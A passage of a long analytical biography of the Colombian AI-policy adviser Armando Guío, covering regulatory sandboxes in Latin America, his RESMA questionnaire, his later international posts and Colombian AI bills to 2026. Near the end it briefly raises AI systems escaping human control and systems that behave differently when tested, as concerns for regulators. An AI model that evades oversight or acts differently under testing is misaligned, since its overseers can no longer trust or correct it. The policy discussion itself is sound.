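Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, planned a sandbox for machine learning and generative AI. According to his OECD biography, Guío advised on it, but in his own account of the project he credits CAF with supporting it and does not mention any role of his own.

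The ANPD wanted to help developers comply with data-protection law and to learn how advanced systems work. Brazilian law already gave people some protection against automated decisions, but its limits hindered algorithmic transparency, which became the sandbox's main subject. Congress was also debating AI bill 2338 of 2023, which would create a supervisory authority, and the ANPD hoped to be recognised as the country's AI regulator. Guío counts this as an advantage, because a sandbox lets an authority try out a new role before a contentious reform. The ANPD's hope of becoming the regulator also gave it a reason to call the sandbox a success.

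To prepare, officials met more than eight foreign authorities that had run sandboxes, and this work helped persuade CAF to pay for part of the project. After more than a year of analysis, officials were still debating which rules they could relax and how. At the end of 2023, Brazil, like Chile, was consulting the public, so there were no participants or results to report.

### The ECLAC study and RESMA

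The German development agency GIZ requested and paid for the ECLAC study, which has a 2024 document number. The 2025 Spanish edition was translated from English. Guío interviewed officials who had worked on six sandboxes in five places and collected more than 60 documents.

| Sandbox | Subject | What Guío reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda | Renewable energy | Built around one Swedish company's wave-power project; no substantial change to the energy sector |
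| Brazil, ANPD | AI and data protection | A year of design; effect on AI law still unknown |
| Colombia, financial regulator | Financial technology | Contributed to new financial legislation |
| Colombia, SIC | AI and privacy | Limited impact and no system for recording lessons |
| Kenya, capital markets authority | Financial technology | Began as a dialogue with firms; later informed thinking about reforms |
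| Malaysia, central bank | Financial technology | Lessons on digital identity; changes in the law that widened the bank's powers |

The financial regulators did best. Those in Kenya and Colombia had first run innovation hubs, where firms can ask questions about the rules, so they knew which products raised problems worth testing. The longest-lasting sandboxes had small teams that included technical experts, and some needed more than two years to show results. Guío concluded that countries should not rush to copy sandboxes from richer countries, and he warned of sandbox "fatigue".

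These findings are plausible, but officials have reasons to speak well of projects they ran, and Guío did not report interviews with customers. He also chose documented sandboxes, which excluded most of those that governments announced and then dropped. He had a professional connection with two of the countries, but he still criticised the SIC. He explicitly left open whether sandboxes are worth their cost.

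To help governments decide, Guío designed the Regulatory Sandbox Maturity Assessment (RESMA), a set of twenty unscored questions. The answers place a country at one of three levels.

| Level | What the country has | What Guío advises |
|---|---|---|
| A | No supporting policy, or no clear regulatory question | Do not open a sandbox yet; start with an innovation hub or test space |
| B | Both of these, but doubtful resources or working methods | Build up capacity first |
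| C | All of these, and a way for the results to influence policy | Open the sandbox |

His example is an imaginary country that wants to use generative AI to diagnose disease. Its AI strategy supports regulatory experiments, so it meets the first criterion. It also has a clear question, because patients must authorise every use of their data, even anonymised results, and developers say this blocks their work. The health authority can change the requirement. It has an innovation team and a regional bank willing to help, and it plans a 12-month test with only two participants because only two officials can supervise them. The health ministry and the presidency will follow the results. The country reaches level C based on these answers.

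RESMA would probably have put the SIC's sandbox at level A. Colombia had a supporting policy in CONPES 3975, but by Guío's own account nobody had tied the sandbox to a rule that might change. RESMA would then have recommended starting with an innovation hub, and the SIC's sandbox was close to a hub that gives non-binding guidance.

### Human rights and other criticism

Camacho Gutiérrez compared four European cases (France, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom) with seven in Latin America, where only Colombia had a sandbox in operation. She found that human rights were largely absent from the designs, apart from a few specific references to fundamental rights. Drawing on earlier research, she asks whether people know they are part of a test, who compensates them if it harms them, and whether firms outside the sandbox face stricter rules than those inside. She also wants citizens to take part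 in the discussion.

These objections apply most strongly to sandboxes that relax rules, which few of her cases did. The European authorities mainly gave advice, although Norway's also said it did not intend to take corrective action against participants during the project. Only Spain had a decree that made participants responsible for harm to others.

Customers may still mistake a regulator's help in an advisory sandbox for approval. The British regulator states that its sandbox advice is not an endorsement. The SIC, by contrast, listed greater public trust among the benefits of its sandbox, because people would know that the authority had been involved.

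Guío had answered part of this criticism in the Chilean paper in 2021, writing that a sandbox never puts a fundamental right in doubt and only tests different ways to protect it. He also described the European Commission's proposal, under which participants would stay liable for harm and authorities would have to suspend a test if they could not reduce a serious risk. But one of his eight steps for Chile was to find out how far the law allowed experiments with "different models of liability" towards consumers, and he did not say who would pay if such an experiment went wrong.

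RESMA has the same gap. Its worked example tests a rule on patients' consent, but none of its twenty questions covers how the test might affect patients. Elsewhere in the study, Guío recommends weighing the costs and benefits for everyone affected. He also cites research on "risk-washing", in which a product seems safe because it has been through a sandbox. Adding questions on these two points to RESMA would answer much of the objection.

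Camacho Gutiérrez also examines how CAF and the OECD influenced the spread of sandboxes, and she names them as the main outside influences on Latin American AI principles from 2019 onwards. Guío's career shows how that influence could work. CAF backed his Colombian model, commissioned the Chilean paper and supported the Brazilian project, and he used the OECD's categories to argue that Chile should start testing. This help was useful to the regulators, who were short of money and expertise, but it came from a bank that was already promoting sandboxes, which made other tools less likely to be considered. Camacho Gutiérrez mentions audits, impact assessments and duties of care as alternatives that enthusiasm for sandboxes can crowd out. Guío's 2020 draft of the ethical framework had included some of these, but the Chilean paper compared a sandbox only with other forms of experiment, such as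 hubs, test beds and laws with an expiry date.

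## International roles and recent views, to 2026

Guío was still a consultant to CAF in October 2023, when Brazil's data-protection authority published a call for contributions on its planned AI sandbox. The call, *Consulta à sociedade* (Mejia, Guio and colleagues, 2023), lists him as one of four CAF authors, which is stronger evidence that he advised Brazil than his biography is. His later posts are mostly in international bodies and research networks. The main one is executive director of the Global Network of Internet and Society Centers (NoC).

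### Posts after the work for CAF

Guío joined the law firm Sterlington as an associate after advising the Colombian government on AI and, according to Sterlington's page about him, on blockchain policy and standards. While at the firm, he worked on secondment at UNESCO on global ethics guidelines for generative AI. The page is undated and does not name the guidelines. The secondment was probably in 2023 or 2024, since international bodies mostly took up generative AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the page does not mention the NoC.

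He is also a nonresident scholar in the Center for the U.S. and Mexico at Rice University's Baker Institute, a policy research institute in Houston. The institute's biography, *Armando Guio Español*, lists him as a member of an OECD expert group on AI and risk. According to his Berkman Klein Center biography, he is an expert in working groups with two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNICEF. Neither biography describes what he contributed to these groups.

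The Datasphere Initiative's *Experts* page, which covers members of an international forum on sandboxes, lists Guío's policy fellowship at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet & Society and his past consulting for the World Bank. It also credits him with "key positions in Colombia's government", which probably overstates his role, because documents from the time list him as an outside consultant.

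*Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use*, a CybeRights Center policy note dated September 2026, lists Guío as executive director of the NoC and research affiliate at Harvard Law School. It is the latest dated evidence of his posts.

| Post | Dated evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Associate at Sterlington, seconded to UNESCO | None; probably 2023 or 2024 | Probably past |
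| Consultant to the World Bank | None | Past |
| Executive director of the NoC | November 2024 to September 2026 | Current |
| Research affiliate, Harvard Law School | September 2026 | Current |
| Nonresident scholar, Baker Institute | November 2024 | Listed with no end date |
| Member of the OECD expert group on AI and risk | None | Listed with no end date |
| Expert for the ITU and UNICEF | None | Listed with no end date |
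| Policy fellow, Stanford | None | Listed with no end date |

### The Global Network of Internet and Society Centers

Eight academic centres founded the NoC in 2012 to work together on internet research, teaching and policy. For years the members took turns running it. The Nexa Center in Turin coordinated the network from October 2014 until late 2016, with 80,000 euros from a foundation for its NoC work, and then handed over to ITS Rio. By then the network had 76 centres.

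Academic centres that mainly study the internet and society are full participants, while think tanks and similar bodies can join as affiliates. According to the NoC's *Network Participation*, an executive committee drawn from the founding centres directs the network by "rough consensus", seeking broad agreement without requiring unanimity. The network takes no formal positions on policy, according to Digital Watch's *Network of Internet and Society Research Centres*. Guío can therefore argue for sandboxes in his own name, but not on behalf of the network's hundred universities.

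Most of the work is joint research. ITS Rio's *Global Network of Internet & Society Research Centers* (2017) contains a roadmap under which one centre could invite others into an existing project, or the executive committee could adopt a project for the whole network. The roadmap also included a rapid response mechanism to connect researchers with policymakers on urgent issues. In a later example of joint research, the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin ran a ten-week online "research sprint" on AI and content moderation from August to October 2020, to which the Nexa Center contributed an interview with two of its researchers.

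Guío was executive director of the NoC by November 2024, according to an archived copy of his Baker Institute biography from that month. He had probably worked for the network before becoming director, since his OECD biography gives his present title only in the heading, while the text describes him as a collaborator helping to carry out the network's strategic roadmap.

The network now has an independent hub for the first time, according to *Global Network of Internet & Society Centers*, a page by one of the network's leaders. A hub with its own director can maintain contacts and projects that a rotating secretariat might lose at each handover. The Berkman Klein Center describes Guío's job as leading joint strategies on AI governance, quantum technologies and inclusive innovation.

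### Sandbox projects under Guío

One project during his time as director applied sandboxes to digital public infrastructure, the shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, that other services depend on. NoC members worked on it with Stellenbosch University in South Africa and the TUM Think Tank at the Technical University of Munich. They held a workshop on South Africa and a side event at UNESCO's 2025 forum on AI ethics. *Sandboxes*, a paper by Molnar, Gasser and colleagues in a professional journal on privacy law, then drew on this work. Its five authors include Guío and Sandra Cortesi, who had moderated the 2020 roundtable on his draft ethical framework.

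In his ECLAC study, Guío considers a sandbox successful if a regulator learns something about a rule and can act on it. By that standard, these results are modest. A workshop and an article are early steps that may help a regulator prepare, but South Africa would still need an authority with a clear question and the staff to run a test.

In 2026 he contributed to the CybeRights Center's policy note on sandboxes under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The organisers held a workshop in Brussels on 20 May and collected written answers from experts who could not attend, apparently including Guío. The note does not attribute positions to individuals, so its recommendations are not necessarily his.

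Several of them nevertheless match his criticism of Colombia's privacy sandbox, which left no usable record of its lessons. They want authorities to record failures as well as successes and to pass the lessons on to policymakers. One contributor objects to calling a sandbox a laboratory, because it usually has no hypothesis or repeatable method. He or she would settle for three conditions: each project is designed to shed light on a named problem, officials have enough expertise, time and independence to investigate it, and policymakers are prepared to act on the results. Guío's RESMA questionnaire covers similar topics.

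The note goes further than RESMA on people's rights. It asks how affected communities will take part and warns that good results in a sandbox should not automatically justify weaker safeguards. Sandbox participants are rarely typical, so even if ten carefully chosen firms handle sensitive data safely under a regulator's supervision, a thousand unsupervised firms may not.

### The 2025 essay and advanced AI

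In September 2025 Guío published *Against the Odds* in *ReVista*. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he reflects on Colombia's AI strategy and its reception, and on what "a more aggressive and adaptive AI agenda" for the region might look like. He argues that the region can lead in technology as well as follow.

Guío may want governments to act faster on problems they have identified for themselves, as the word "adaptive" suggests. That would resolve the apparent conflict between "more aggressive" and his advice in the ECLAC study that developing countries not rush into copying sandboxes.

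The region is much closer to leading in AI policy than to controlling the technology. Colombia wrote an ethical framework and opened an AI sandbox early, and other countries can learn from both without buying Colombian technology. UN Trade and Development expects the AI market to reach 4.8 trillion dollars by 2033, with infrastructure, investment and knowledge concentrated in a few economies and companies. Latinoamérica21's *Brazil and AI diplomacy* recommends domestic infrastructure where possible, and regional cooperation and diplomacy where a country cannot be autonomous alone. Guío has favoured regional cooperation since his 2018 interview.

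His position on catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that escapes human control, is uncertain. In 2020 he set general AI aside as a distraction from present harms, and his membership of an OECD group on risk does not show that he has changed his mind. The CybeRights note touches on a related problem, AI agents that break a task into parts and act on them. It recommends that developers test the limits of what an agent may do, decide when it must refer a matter to a person, and build in points where someone can intervene in time. These measures address loss of control in a single product, but not what a regulator should do about a system that behaves differently when tested.

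### Colombian policy after Duque

Under Duque's successor, Gustavo Petro, Colombia published CONPES 4144 on 14 February 2025. It runs to 2030 and deals only with AI, whereas CONPES 3975 had treated AI as part of a wider digital policy. According to Digital Watch, it aims to strengthen research, infrastructure, governance, training and access to data. Some of these aims concern capacity, which Guío also stresses in RESMA.

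Petro's government also wanted a law. Its science ministry introduced bill 043 of 2025, which merged more than thirteen earlier proposals, and in September 2025 Petro asked Congress to treat it as urgent. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* compares the bill's three levels of risk to a traffic light. The bill would have banned a few uses, including covert manipulation and scoring citizens by their behaviour. It would have required strict supervision of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, state subsidies and police investigations. For everything else, such as customer-service chatbots, the main duty would have been to tell people they were dealing with AI.

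Guío's earlier recommendations overlap with the bill in several places.

| Subject | Bill 043 of 2025 | Guío's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Ban on live use in public, unless a judge allowed it in an urgent case | Suspend it in sensitive public settings (2020) |
| High-risk uses | Binding rules and strict supervision | Ethical principles first, binding rules once evidence supports them (2020) |
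| Oversight | A new authority led by the science ministry | For sandboxes, several authorities together, because one has too narrow a view (2020) |
| Experiments | Test zones for companies and public bodies | A sandbox only with a clear question, enough staff and a way to influence policy (ECLAC study) |
| Liability | Civil and criminal liability for misuse | Joint liability of designers, developers and users, unless one is shown to be responsible (2020) |

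The largest difference is the order of events. Suppose a ministry uses AI to decide who receives a subsidy. The 2021 ethical framework relies on the ministry to report the system voluntarily. Bill 043 would have placed the system under supervision from the start. Guío's approach would be to try the system on a limited number of applications, count how many eligible people it turns down, and then write the rule.

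Testing first makes sense when officials do not know what a good rule would be, but a sandbox can also follow a law. CybeRights points out that duties in the AI Act such as "human oversight" take on practical meaning only when someone applies them to a real system, and that a test can reveal where laws conflict. Colombia could have passed the bill and used its test zones in this way. Applicants for the subsidy would then have had legal protection during the experiment, which Guío's approach of testing first does not guarantee.

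Congress never voted on the bill. It lapsed on 19 June 2026 because Colombian law shelves bills that do not pass within two legislative sessions. Another general AI bill, modelled on the European law, had failed about a year earlier. Colombia still has no general AI law six years after Guío described ethical principles as a first step. Because Congress ran out of time, the delay does not prove him wrong about the value of evidence. But the privacy sandbox gave legislators little of the evidence that was supposed to precede binding rules.

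Some harms would have been hard to address under either the bill or Guío's approach. In September 2026 the journalist Camilo Andrés García documented a Facebook page with 1,146 AI-generated videos and 384.5 million views. All 50 videos that mentioned the new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, favoured his government and showed reporters and witnesses who do not exist. García did not find out who ran the page or connect it to the government. Some commenters took the videos for real events even though Facebook had labelled them as AI content, so a duty to disclose the use of AI would have been a weak remedy. The videos' makers would probably not have volunteered for a sandbox either.

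Legislators tried again within weeks with at least three general proposals. Bill 025 of 2026 largely repeats the lapsed text but adds principles on local knowledge and free competition, according to a lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026). It was before Congress in August. Another lawyer expected the new government not to support it as it stood, because such rules could harm the industry.

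De la Espriella has emphasised adoption of AI. In September he promised to make it a state policy and named David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, as his unpaid chief adviser on AI, according to Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026). It is unclear whether he will keep CONPES 4144, which has four years left to run but lacks the force of law.

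Public agencies continue to write guidance. Pulzo's *Colombia propone guía para regular el uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that in late November the national procurement agency proposed a guide to using AI in public contracts, covering transparency and human supervision. The guide is closer to Guío's 2020 approach than bill 043 was, because it deals with one use of AI in the public sector and the agency can revise it without going through Congress.
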